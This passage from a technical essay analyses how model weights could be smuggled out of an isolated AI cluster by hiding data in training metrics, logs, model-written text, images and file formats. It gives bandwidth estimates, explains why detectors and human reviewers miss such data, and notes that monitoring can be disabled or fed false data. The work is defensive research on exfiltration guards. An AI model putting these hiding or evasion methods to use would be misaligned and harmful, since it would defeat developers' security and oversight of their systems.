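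Full answers are far larger. If each answer is 500 tokens, the models write two billion tokens a day, or about 8 GB of text at four characters per token. Much of that text is predictable to anyone who knows the question and has a similar model.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how predictable LLM-generated text is by calculating a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point. The base-2 logarithm of the branching factor is the entropy per token.

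| Text | Branching factor | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to science and mathematics exam questions, six models | 1.23 to 1.35 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Stories, before training as an assistant | 4.05 | 2.0 |
| Stories, after training as an assistant | 2.17 | 1.1 |

At 0.4 bits per token, the answers in the example have 100 MB of entropy a day, so hiding 62.5 GB in them would take 625 days. With stories from a trained assistant, it would take about 227 days. Even stories from the unaligned model have only 2 bits of entropy per token, about 6% of the roughly 32 bits that a token takes up, so the 10% that Brown and colleagues assumed looks high for model-written text that has to pass as honest.

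Longer answers can hold more hidden data. Models trained to reason at length before answering had the lowest branching factor in the exam tests, 1.23. If such a model writes 10,000 tokens per question instead of 500, the total entropy rises even though each token is more predictable, and the exfiltration time falls to about 42 days.

The prompt and the sampling settings also affect the entropy of a model's answers. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped before falling again. An attacker who can choose the evaluation questions may therefore be able to get answers with more entropy than the exam answers had. Yang and colleagues measured the exam answers with sampling settings that favor likely words, and settings that favor them less would raise the numbers.

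These limits apply only to an attacker who keeps the text statistically normal. If nobody checks the text, the attacker can choose every token freely, and each token carries log₂(vocabulary size) bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits per token, and sending 62.5 GB takes about 15 days. The text would be gibberish, so even a crude filter would catch it. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that existing methods of hiding data in model-written text come close to the entropy limit without damaging the text so obviously.

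### Images

Anyone who has the numbers behind a plot and the plotting program can reproduce every pixel, so the plot has zero entropy given the numbers. But the image is much bigger than the data behind it. A plot 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high takes up 1.8 MB uncompressed, compared with 4 KB for 1,000 losses. A developer that releases the image without the numbers gives an attacker 450 times as much data to hide weights in.

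Unlike charts, generated pictures and photographs aren't drawn from a small table of numbers. A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 1.57 million bits. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of those bits could carry a message without visibly changing the picture. They studied watermarks, which companies put into pictures to record their origin, but the same limits apply to stolen data.

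Petrov and colleagues measured visible change by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Higher values mean a closer match, and watermark designers generally aim for more than 40 decibels. At that level, the theoretical limit for a plain gray picture is around 600,000 bits. A scheme they built by hand reached 456,509 bits at 42 decibels, which is 7 bits per pixel or 29% of the raw picture. They report results in bits per color value, and each pixel has three color values, so this equals 2.3 in their units.

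Plain gray pictures can hide the most data. In completely black or white areas, the values can move in only one direction, which reduces the capacity by at most three bits per pixel. A high PSNR means only that a person is unlikely to notice the change. A program might easily detect the tiny variations in a supposedly flat gray picture, so the limit of 7 bits per pixel applies to an attacker who only has to fool human viewers.

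Capacity falls sharply if the hidden data has to survive changes to the picture. Using a simplified model of heavy JPEG compression, Petrov and colleagues calculated that at least 26,757 bits would survive. For the most severe cropping they tested, the guaranteed minimum was 904 bits, although a less cautious estimate was about 100,000. Working watermark systems typically store only 100 to 200 bits, and the best one Petrov and colleagues trained stored 1,024. However, those watermarks have to survive many kinds of editing, which a thief's hidden data would not need to do if the pictures cross the guard unaltered.

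If each of the 1,000 runs in the example cluster releases ten sample pictures an hour, the cluster sends out 240,000 pictures a day, or 47 GB uncompressed. At 456,509 hidden bits per picture, they could carry 62.5 GB in 4.6 days. At the guaranteed JPEG figure, this would take 78 days. Larger pictures would shorten both times in proportion to their number of pixels, so pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would take one-sixteenth as long.

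Very little of an image's raw data affects what a viewer sees. Petrov and colleagues cite image compressors that represent a 256 by 256 picture with 10,240 bits, less than 1% of its raw size. They discard fine detail, which could matter to a researcher looking for small flaws in generated pictures.

### Unused space in file formats

Files can also hold data that has no effect on what the reader sees. A JPEG picture can include more than one comment, each up to 65,533 bytes long. A single full comment is larger than the 57,000 bytes that the hand-built scheme fitted into the pixels of a small picture. A PDF can contain objects that no page displays. Cankaya and colleagues note that when a service sends a model's answer to customers one token at a time, each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging, some fifty times the size of the token. They also cite earlier work that hid messages in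 the padding added to network packets only to bring them up to a minimum length.

Formats that allow several ways to write the same thing can also hide data, though less obviously. If N valid files have the same meaning, the choice between them can carry log₂ N bits. A format with four equivalent ways to write each number can therefore carry 2 hidden bits per number. The example cluster logs 8.64 billion numbers a day, so this method alone could carry 2.2 GB a day, more than twice the daily cap of 1 GB used earlier.

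A simpler format removes this capacity. A format's grammar is the set of rules for which files are valid. If the grammar allows no comments, padding or optional parts, and only one way to write any given content, then N is 1 and log₂ N is zero. A simple grammar is also easier to enforce, because a short program can check every byte of a file against it.

Security researchers developed this idea, known as language-theoretic security, originally to prevent break-ins. They argued that many break-ins happen because programs start processing a file before confirming it is valid, or because two programs read the same complicated file differently. Their remedy is to define acceptable input with as simple a grammar as possible and reject everything else before processing begins. The US defense research agency DARPA funded similar work in a program called SafeDocs, which looked for safer, simpler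 subsets of existing formats such as PDF and more reliable ways to build the programs that read them.

Both efforts mainly aimed to keep malicious files from harming the computers that open them. A simple grammar, like the guard's other structural controls, would not change the 16 noisy bits of each metric.

### The example cluster's outflow without restrictions

The table below shows the example cluster's daily output before any restrictions, under the assumptions above and with one plot per run per hour. Sizes are for uncompressed files with no unused space. The unpredictable part is how much of the output an attacker could use for hidden data while keeping the output statistically normal. For sample pictures, it is how much hidden data a human viewer would probably miss. The full answers are 500-token answers to exam questions.

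| Output | Raw size per day | Unpredictable part per day | Days to carry 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 metrics per run | 34.6 GB | 17.3 GB | 3.6 |
| Loss only | 34.6 MB | 17.3 MB | 3,600 |
| Logs | 17.3 GB | 1.7 GB | 36 |
| Total evaluation scores | 16 KB | 5 KB | 12.5 million |
| Pass or fail for each question | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB at most | 125,000 |
| Full answers | 8 GB | 0.1 GB | 625 |
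| Plots, if the guard has the numbers | 43.2 GB | None | Never |
| Sample pictures | 47.2 GB | 13.7 GB | 4.6 |

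## What automated inspection can and cannot detect

An attacker who hides more data in an output than its unpredictable part can carry makes it differ statistically from outputs with no hidden data. A program in the guard may detect this, depending on how large the difference is and how many outputs the program can compare.

### The prisoners' problem

Researchers usually describe the situation with a story that Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every message between them. If he finds a code, he puts them both in solitary confinement, so their messages have to look innocent. In the isolated cluster, the attacker's software is Alice, the receiver outside is Bob and the outbound guard is the warden.

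A passive warden only reads the prisoners' messages and decides whether to raise an alarm, while an active warden also changes the messages in transit. A guard that inspects files without altering them is a passive warden. Researchers normally assume that the warden knows everything about the prisoners' method except their shared secret key.

### How the difference limits detection

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the warden's decision as a statistical test. The warden receives an output and decides whether it came from an honest process with probability distribution *C* or an altered process with distribution *S*. The warden wrongly flags an honest output with probability α, the false-positive rate, and misses an altered output with probability β.

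Cachin measured the difference between the two distributions by their relative entropy:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs *x*. D is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Any detector's error rates must satisfy

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(C‖S)

No program can beat this limit, because processing data never increases the relative entropy between two distributions. If the relative entropy D is 0.1 bits and the guard must never raise a false alarm, the probability β that it misses an altered output is at least 2^(−0.1), or about 93%.

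The hourly status field makes a small test case. Suppose an attacker uses each of its three rare values 2% of the time instead of the honest 1%. The field can then carry 0.42 hidden bits per reading, up from 0.24, and the relative entropy is

0.97 log₂ (0.97 / 0.94) + 0.03 log₂ (0.01 / 0.02) ≈ 0.014 bits

Under Cachin's limit, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most about 3% of the altered readings. The best real detector catches 2%, by flagging one of the three rare values. A single reading therefore gives almost no evidence of whether it was altered.

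A month of readings makes alteration much easier to detect. In 720 hours, an unaltered field takes a rare value about 22 times and the altered field about 43 times. If the guard raises an alarm at 34 or more, it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of unaltered months and misses only about 6% of altered ones. An attacker who accepts that risk can send about 300 bits a month. An attacker who matches the unaltered field's frequencies exactly can send only 174 bits, but counting values will not detect this, however many readings there are.

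Cachin warned that such results are only as reliable as their model of data without hidden messages. Prisoners who ordinarily exchanged random bits could hide an encrypted message perfectly, because good encryption also looks like random bits, but no warden would allow that exchange.

An AI developer's automated guard may be unable to detect model weights hidden in logged training metrics. If the 16 or so noise bits in each metric are independent of each other and of everything else in the file, and are equally likely to be 0 or 1, then replacing them with encrypted weights leaves the distribution unchanged. The relative entropy between the distributions with and without hidden weights is therefore zero, and the guard can do no better than guess whether a file contains them.

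### When hiding is undetectable

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that undetectable hiding is possible under fairly general conditions. Here, "undetectable" means that no program can tell the honest and altered distributions apart in a realistic amount of computing time, even if the distributions aren't identical. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on this assumption. In the proof, the warden can study as many honest samples as he likes and even choose the messages that Alice hides, and he still can't tell whether she is hiding anything.

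The proof requires that Alice and Bob share a secret key and that the honest data be somewhat unpredictable. When the data is divided into blocks, every possible value of a block must have a probability below 50%. A block can span several messages, so even a predictable channel qualifies if the blocks are long enough. For the status field, a block would have to be 23 readings long, because the chance of 23 "normal" readings in a row is just under 50%. The basic method hides at most one bit per block, so the attacker would get at most about one bit a day.

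The most demanding assumption is that Alice can draw fresh samples from the honest process whenever she wants, each taking into account everything sent so far. Hopper and colleagues called this the weakest point of their methods. A person writing letters, for example, can't produce many independent versions of the same letter, and a real warden could exploit that.

An attacker inside an AI cluster is in a much better position than the prisoners. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the attacker can rerun it from the same point as often as they like. An image generator can produce many pictures from one request. Repeating a training run is expensive, but the attacker may not need to, because they can study the noise digits of past metrics.

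### The square root law

If the attacker's idea of honest data is slightly wrong, every altered output leaves a small statistical trace, and these traces accumulate. Suppose the changes add *m* unusual values to a record of *n* honest values. The number of unusual values in honest data varies by chance, by an amount that grows with √*n*, so the changes stand out once *m* is large compared with √*n*. To keep the risk of detection constant as the record grows, the attacker can increase *m* only in proportion to √*n*.

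Under the square root law of steganography, the amount of data that can be hidden safely grows with the square root of the amount of data it is hidden in (the cover data). Ker and colleagues tested the law in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), using four detectors and three methods of hiding data in digital images, and found that the safe amount followed it closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) formally proves the law for honest data in which each element depends only on the one before it, assuming the changes are independent of each other. The law does not apply to an attacker who perfectly reproduces the distribution of honest data and can therefore hide an amount proportional to the amount of cover data.

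More recent experiments suggest that the law underestimates how much data can be safely hidden in images. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studied a sender who uses a detector to decide how much to hide in each image. The experiments used ALASKA II, a collection of 75,000 images, and let the warden combine evidence from up to 4,096 of them. When the sender and the warden used the same detector, the amount the sender could safely hide in n images grew as n^0.79 to n^0.85. The paper attributes this to a substantial minority of images in which hidden data hardly affects the detector's output.

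The exponent makes a large difference to a theft. Suppose an attacker can safely take 1 GB from the first day's outputs and wants the 62.5 GB compressed model.

| Growth of the safe total | Days to take 62.5 GB |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the cover data | 62.5 |
| n^0.85 | 130 |
| n^0.79 | 188 |
| Square root | 3,906 |

These figures extrapolate the image results far beyond the 4,096 pictures that Dworetzky and Fridrich tested, and they hold only if the guard keeps and compares records from the whole period. Under the square root law, the attacker could add only about 50 MB on the hundredth day.

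The safe total usually grew more slowly when the warden's detector differed from the sender's. The warden's detector didn't have to be the better one for this to happen. In one pairing, the exponent fell to 0.50. A developer therefore benefits from training its own detector and keeping it outside the cluster, where the attacker can't copy it.

Research outputs fall on both sides of the line between perfect and imperfect hiding:

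| Output | Can the attacker match the honest distribution? |
|---|---|
| Model-written answers | Yes, by running the model |
| Random identifiers in logs | Yes |
| Noise digits of training metrics | Nearly, if the digits are independent |
| Generated pictures | Yes, if the attacker controls how the model generates them |
| Finished pictures that the attacker alters | Only approximately |
| Timers, temperatures and power readings | Only approximately |

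According to the 2009 proof, perfect hiding is unlikely for complex data such as digital media, because neither the hider nor the warden knows the honest distribution exactly. That was reasonable when the honest data came from cameras and people, but it is much less reasonable when the data comes from a model that the attacker can run.

Training metrics are the hardest data to classify as detectable or undetectable. The last digits of each metric look random on their own, but different metrics may be related. If a run logs the loss on each of eight processors and also their average, the average must match the eight losses to within rounding error. If an attacker changed the digits of each number separately, a short program could detect the mismatch. An attacker who knew about the check could keep the numbers consistent, but could then hide data in only eight of the nine.

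### Image detectors

Detectors work very well on altered pictures that resemble those they trained on. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on 12 methods of hiding pictures or text inside other pictures. It used two image collections, ALASKA#2 and DIV2K, and scored the detectors by F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. On ALASKA#2, the two best detectors averaged 0.996 and 0.997 for hidden pictures and about 0.97 for hidden text. An older detector built on hand-designed statistics averaged 0.796 for hidden pictures and 0.581 for hidden text.

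Hiding data so that a person would not notice it gave little protection against automated detectors. The hiding method that changed the ALASKA#2 pictures least had a signal-to-noise ratio of 44 decibels, above the usual target for watermarks, but the two best detectors scored 0.997 and 0.999 against it. The earlier figure of 7 hidden bits per pixel, based on what a human viewer would miss, is therefore too high for an attacker who faces a good detector. Detection takes about 1.5 milliseconds per picture, so checking all 240,000 sample pictures that the example cluster releases in a day would take six minutes.

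The same detectors often failed on unfamiliar pictures or hiding methods. For one hiding method, four detectors that had scored 0.97 to 0.99 on ALASKA#2 scored 0.01 to 0.03 on DIV2K, which means they missed nearly every altered picture. One of the two best detectors fell from 0.98 to 0.01 when it was trained on one hiding method and tested on two others. The hider in these tests didn't adapt to the detector or know which one the defender was using, so the failures came from ordinary differences in data and method.

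Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, measured how unfamiliar cameras affect the detection of hidden data. They used photographs by three Flickr users, each with a different camera and unknown editing habits, and hid data in some of the photographs. They compared a detector trained on the same user's pictures with detectors trained on pictures from elsewhere. Half the test pictures contained hidden data, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

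| Camera | Trained on the same source | Trained on other pictures | Trained on adapted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 1% | 38% | 8–10% |
| Nikon | 3% | 33% | 9–12% |
| Canon | 1% | 46% | 25–28% |

For the last column, Abecidan and colleagues used 500 unlabeled pictures from each user to estimate how the user had edited them, then processed the training pictures in the same way. This greatly improved detection for two of the cameras. But the test was easy in other respects, because the hiding method was known and each picture contained a lot of hidden data.

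A developer knows its own image software far better than an analyst knows an unfamiliar camera. It can generate as many images without hidden data as it needs and retrain the detector whenever the model changes. But it has to make sure those images are clean, because an attacker already inside the cluster could alter them. Encouragingly, the adaptation method still worked when all 500 sample images contained hidden data. Familiarity with the image source doesn't, however, help a detector recognize a hiding method it has not seen before.

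Small amounts of hidden data are also harder to detect. *Stego Battlefield* mostly tested methods that hide a lot, including whole pictures. *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography* (2025) reports results for one hiding method, designed to stay close to the honest statistics, at three rates. I have converted its figures to average error rates here:

| Hidden bits per pixel | Detector's error rate | Days to carry 62.5 GB in the example cluster |
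|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43% | 318 |
| 0.20 | 42% | 159 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 79 |

A detector that forced the attacker to hide 0.2 bits per pixel instead of 7 would lengthen the theft from 4.6 days to over five months, even though it could barely distinguish a single altered picture from an unaltered one.

### Detectors for model-written text

Hidden data is harder for the guard to detect in text than in pictures, because the attacker can run the model that wrote the text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a shift from early methods based on language models to methods designed for provable security by preserving the model's probabilities at each step. An attacker who uses one of these later methods leaves no difference in word frequencies for a detector to learn.

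Yan and Murawaki tested one such method in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), using text from three fairly old language models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b. They trained two detectors, based on BERT and RoBERTa, to distinguish texts with hidden data from the three models' ordinary output. The detectors were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Each text in the main experiments hid only 128 bits, which takes about 22 tokens with GPT-2, so the detectors had little text to analyze. But Yan and Murawaki also proved that their method leaves the probability of every token unchanged, so longer texts wouldn't help a detector.

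*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* discusses filters that look for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. These filters take almost no compute and can stop crude attempts, but an attacker can evade them by writing the same data in another form, such as words.

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, an online post written in response to Greenblatt's upload limits, proposes a better filter, in which a small language model calculates the perplexity of all outgoing text. Perplexity is low for ordinary writing and would be high for weights sent as gibberish. The guard would block or flag any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

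The proposal suggests that the guard could handle false alarms by releasing the flagged text, as long as its total stayed small. At 100 MB of flagged text a day, a thief would need 20,000 days to take a 2 TB model, or 1,250 days with 16-fold compression. A research cluster can run the filter before releasing text because it has no customers waiting. The post suggests running it after the text has left, to avoid delaying customers.

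A commenter on the post argued that compression would work better than the perplexity filter. Low perplexity only shows that the text is compressible, and an attacker can still hide data in whatever unpredictability remains, so the developer might as well compress the text and set a hard limit on the compressed size. The post's author replied that the filter works best against someone who controls only some of the machines, and that a developer could use both methods. Neither reported any experiments.

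In the example cluster, a perfect filter would limit the attacker to the entropy of honest exam answers, lengthening the theft from about 15 days to 625. The attacker could still smuggle out 100 MB a day, which the filter could not stop. A real filter would slow the theft less, because some honest text is surprising and the guard has to set its threshold high enough to let that text through.

Perplexity filters also work poorly on numerical files. A language model can't predict the noise digits of a genuine loss value, so even a metrics file with no hidden data has high perplexity. A threshold high enough to pass such files also passes encrypted data hidden in the same digits, while a low threshold flags every metrics file.

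### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose each of the 1,000 training runs sends out about 42 small files an hour, or about a million files a day in total. A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would then raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

Most of its alarms will be false even during a theft. If an attacker alters ten files that day and the detector catches nine, the developer gets about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. The share of real alarms is

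πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the fraction of files that are altered, t is the fraction of altered files the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Laboratory tests usually avoid the problem by using equal numbers of honest and altered files. With π at 50%, the same detector would be right about 99.9% of the times it raised an alarm.

High scores in published tests are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a guard. Sun and colleagues drew 7,200 pictures from ALASKA#2 and kept 1,440 of them for testing. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,440 honest pictures, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 0.2% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 2,000 false alarms per million honest files.

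To get down to one false alarm a day, the developer would need a false-positive rate of one in a million. Confirming that rate would mean testing about three million unaltered files, which the example cluster produces in three days, without a single alarm. But a detector with such a low false-positive rate usually misses more altered files. The developer could instead have people review the alarms, or recompute the flagged outputs and compare the results.

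### Pooling evidence over time

Smuggling out a terabyte of weights requires getting a very large number of files past the guard, while smuggling out a password takes only one. The guard can therefore look for a rise in the total number of alarms instead of evaluating each file separately.

Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of honest files and 1% of altered ones. It would be nearly useless for judging a single file. If a million files leave the cluster each day and all are honest, it raises about 1,000 alarms a day, give or take about 32 by chance. If an attacker alters 10,000 of those files each day, the detector raises about 90 extra alarms a day. That could be a coincidence on one day, but after 30 days there are about 2,700 extra alarms, more than 15 times the variation expected by chance.

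Averaging scores improves detection in pictures too. At 0.2 hidden bits per pixel, the detector was wrong about 42% of the time on a single picture. If its scores follow a bell curve and its errors on different pictures are independent, averaging the scores of 100 pictures would cut the error rate to about 2.4%. The example cluster releases 100 pictures every 36 seconds.

In Cachin's analysis, if outputs are independent and each differs from an honest output by D bits of relative entropy, the best detector's chance of missing the attacker falls roughly as 2^(−nD) after *n* outputs. Even a tiny D is therefore enough to expose the attacker if the guard can observe enough outputs, and a cap on outgoing data gives the guard time to do so.

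The calculation assumes that honest outputs stay the same from month to month, but in a research cluster they don't. Researchers start new kinds of runs, update the software and change what they log. If such changes shift the number of false alarms by 10%, the guard can't tell whether 100 extra alarms come from an attacker or a new software version, however long it waits. The attacker in the example could then alter about 11,000 files a day without standing out.

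How much that matters depends on how much data each file can hide. At 100 bytes per file, 11,000 files a day could carry out 1.1 MB, and 62.5 GB would take more than 150 years. At 10 KB per file, it would take about a year and a half. Keeping files small, with little room for hidden data, therefore makes detection easier as well as reducing the leakage that counts against the budget.

None of this works against perfect hiding. If altered files trigger alarms exactly as often as unaltered ones, there are no extra alarms to count, however many files are inspected. In the formula, D is zero, so the chance of a miss doesn't fall as the number of files grows. For model-written answers, and perhaps for the noise digits of training metrics, a guard that only inspects the outputs can limit a skilled attacker's leak to the entropy of honest outputs but can't reduce it further.

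### Testing a guard

The NIST control on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), also calls for regular exfiltration tests. To test for hidden data, testers would act as an attacker inside the cluster and try to get a file of random bytes past the guard to a colleague outside. The file can safely stand in for the weights because encrypted weights also look random.

The test would mainly measure how many bits per day the colleague recovers correctly before the guard raises an alarm. The testers would also need to report the false-positive rate on honest outputs, because a guard that flags everything would pass. If the colleague recovered 10 MB a day for a month without an alarm, stealing the compressed model at that rate would take 6,250 days, assuming the guard didn't catch the thief later.

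The failures that Sun and colleagues found suggest that the testers should also use hiding methods that the detector didn't train on, and repeat the test after the developer changes its models or logging software. They should run the test once with full knowledge of the detector, because an attacker inside the cluster may have obtained a copy.

The detector studies described here tested pictures and text, not loss curves or numerical training logs, so their error rates don't apply to those data. A developer would have to measure error rates on its own logs. Even then, a test can show only how much data a particular team managed to get out. A more skilled attacker might get out more, up to the limit set by the entropy of the outputs.

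## What human reviewers can catch

A person usually reviews a detector's alarms, and a cautious developer may want someone to approve every file before it leaves the cluster. A reviewer who knows the research can judge whether anyone needs an output, whether it came from an approved job, and whether its size and content look normal. But people can't see most of the places where weights could be hidden.

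| Output | What a reviewer can notice | What a reviewer can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Loss file | A run nobody approved, extra columns, an implausible curve | Changes to the last digits |
| Log | Unfamiliar fields, far more lines than usual | Altered identifiers and timestamps |
| Model's answers | Gibberish, answers to questions nobody asked | A choice between two equally natural words |
| Sample picture | An unrelated subject, too many pictures | Small changes to pixels |

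Reviewers can help most by asking whether anyone needs the output. If the example cluster reported only each run's loss instead of 1,000 metrics, stealing the compressed model through the noise digits would take almost ten years instead of 3.6 days. A reviewer could achieve this by questioning the other 999 metrics, without finding any hidden data. The developer also has to make that decision only once for each kind of output, not for every file.

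### Output checking in health research

Organizations that hold health records and official statistics already review research results this way. Researchers analyze the confidential data inside a secure environment, and staff check the results before release. One such environment is OpenSAFELY, which the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed for research on health records.

An OpenSAFELY researcher checks the results for privacy problems, then submits a request explaining what each file shows. Two checkers examine the files independently and mark each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), all checkers take formal training and pass an exam. They see the results inside the secure environment and have no direct access to the raw data. An AI developer's reviewers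 wouldn't need access to the weights either, but they would have to read the files on a computer the guard controls, because a file that reaches a reviewer's ordinary laptop has already left the cluster.

OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives the most common reasons for rejection:

| Problem | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | About 30% |
| Too little explanation | About 25% |
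| Small counts not properly removed | About 20% |
| Data behind a figure or average missing | About 10% |
| Unsupported file type | About 10% |

Researchers have to remove any count of seven or fewer, because someone could identify a patient from a very small group. Some of the rules for patient data would also limit how much could be hidden in research data leaving an AI cluster. Rounding removes digits that could carry hidden data, and a ban on unsupported file types keeps out formats with unused space.

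However, the checkers look for mistakes. The Bennett Institute describes the danger as summary results that "could accidentally disclose information". A researcher could deliberately encode patient records in the choice of rounded counts and still satisfy every rule in the table. OpenSAFELY's record shows that human review before release is workable, but it is not evidence that reviewers can find steganography.

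The checkers also depend on what researchers tell them, and in an AI cluster the person explaining why an output is needed might be the one stealing the weights. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains that checkers treat rules as guidelines and consider the context of each result. This is more flexible than applying fixed rules, but it takes longer and requires specialist training.

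The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Checkers recorded their time on 75 requests, of which about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. Researchers waited much longer for an answer, with 49% of requests answered within two days and 91% within seven. The UK's Office for National Statistics has a five-day turnaround for a similar service. These waits are too long for a researcher who needs a loss curve to decide whether to stop a run that afternoon.

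### What software can take over

*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a set of tools developed by British universities and data services that automates part of the checking. Researchers replace their usual commands for making tables and fitting statistical models with SACRO's versions. The software produces the result, tests it against the environment's rules, such as a minimum group size, and immediately warns the researcher about any problem. A viewer then highlights doubtful cells for the human checker, who still decides whether to release the result.

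Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish service for health data, ran the SACRO software on old projects that people had already checked. It found SACRO as accurate as a human checker, though the published account gives no error rates. Smith and colleagues hoped SACRO would reduce the workload in busy environments, where checking could take more than ten days.

Green, one of the project's leaders, reports that in its first trials in working data services, SACRO failed for some users with older statistical software and didn't recognize a well-established command in Stata, a statistics program. AI researchers change their software often, so a similar tool for training logs would need constant maintenance.

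Reviewers who check each result separately can also miss leaks that appear only when results are combined. Two harmless tables can reveal facts about one person if someone subtracts one from the other, and Smith and colleagues say there is "no current satisfactory solution" to this problem. Stolen weights would be spread over many outputs, each of which could look harmless to a reviewer. A running total of the data released to each researcher or project would show the reviewer how much had already left.

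### Searching for something rare

Most reviewers would never see a real theft, and people are worse at finding things they rarely encounter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which viewers doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

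The difference was even larger in Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players looked for 78 prohibited items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, Mitroff and Biggs found that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an attacker altered ten of the million files leaving a cluster each day, altered files would be at least 100 times rarer than most of the game's rarest items.

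People may miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become less able to recognize them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for this explanation. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items didn't reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

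Feedback after every image made people even more inclined to answer that nothing was there, probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Reviewers in a cluster would seldom learn whether a file they had approved was harmless, so this bias could be weaker in them than in experiments with constant feedback.

A developer can counter the effect by planting test files. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners who spot one that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. About half the students also got 50 test trials scattered among the ordinary ones, all containing a T. The rest got a single block of 50 test trials, half of which contained a T. Students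 got feedback after every test trial. Both arrangements helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without significantly increasing false alarms.

The benefit depended on how closely the tests resembled the real targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. Planted files with unapproved columns would probably help reviewers notice unapproved columns, but not a kind of theft the developer hadn't thought of. Planted files also can't help when altered and unaltered files look identical to reviewers, because making reviewers more suspicious then only produces more false alarms.

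### How General Electric caught Xiaoqing Zheng

In July 2018, Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric's power division, hid 40 encrypted files about turbine seals in a picture of a sunrise. He emailed the picture from his work account to his personal one with the subject line "nice view". The Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Zheng* (2024) describes how the company began watching him.

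In November 2017 the FBI learned, during an unrelated investigation, that Zheng had given a talk at a university in Nanjing, and suspected that the talk contained GE's proprietary information. The FBI told GE, whose head of cybersecurity found more than 400 encrypted files on Zheng's work computer. The head of cybersecurity had never known a GE employee to encrypt files on a work computer. In June 2018 GE secretly installed software that recorded Zheng's screen whenever he used the encryption program. About three weeks later, the software recorded him hiding the files in the picture.

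The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2019) doesn't mention the FBI's tip, but it also says the encrypted files were the reason for the monitoring. The picture itself aroused no suspicion. Code and Dagger's *Engineer Allegedly Hid Stolen Files in Sunset Photo* quotes the criminal complaint, which says someone routinely monitoring GE's email "would only have seen a photograph of a sunset" unless they knew where to look in the image's code.

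Zheng had already used the method successfully. In June 2017 he emailed himself a picture of bamboo shoots containing three GE files, and that October he sent two more pictures with hidden files. The court's account gives no sign that anyone at GE questioned these pictures at the time. Zheng told the FBI that he had used steganography fewer than ten times before.

In March 2022 a jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on four other counts and couldn't agree on seven, according to the Second Circuit. The Justice Department's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* gives his sentence as 24 months in prison, a $7,500 fine and a year of supervised release. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024.

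A reviewer who had to approve each file might well have stopped the sunrise picture, because no turbine project needs one. But a sunrise could be a normal output of a cluster that trains an image generator. GE also controlled the computer where it installed the monitoring software. An attacker who controls the cluster's software might disable such monitoring or feed it false information, though the monitoring would still be useful against an employee without that control.

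Stealing weights would take far more pictures than Zheng sent. Petrov and colleagues hid 57,000 bytes in a small picture. At that rate, the 62.5 GB compressed model would fill about 1.1 million small pictures. Nobody could explain emailing that many, but the example cluster releases as many sample pictures in less than five days.

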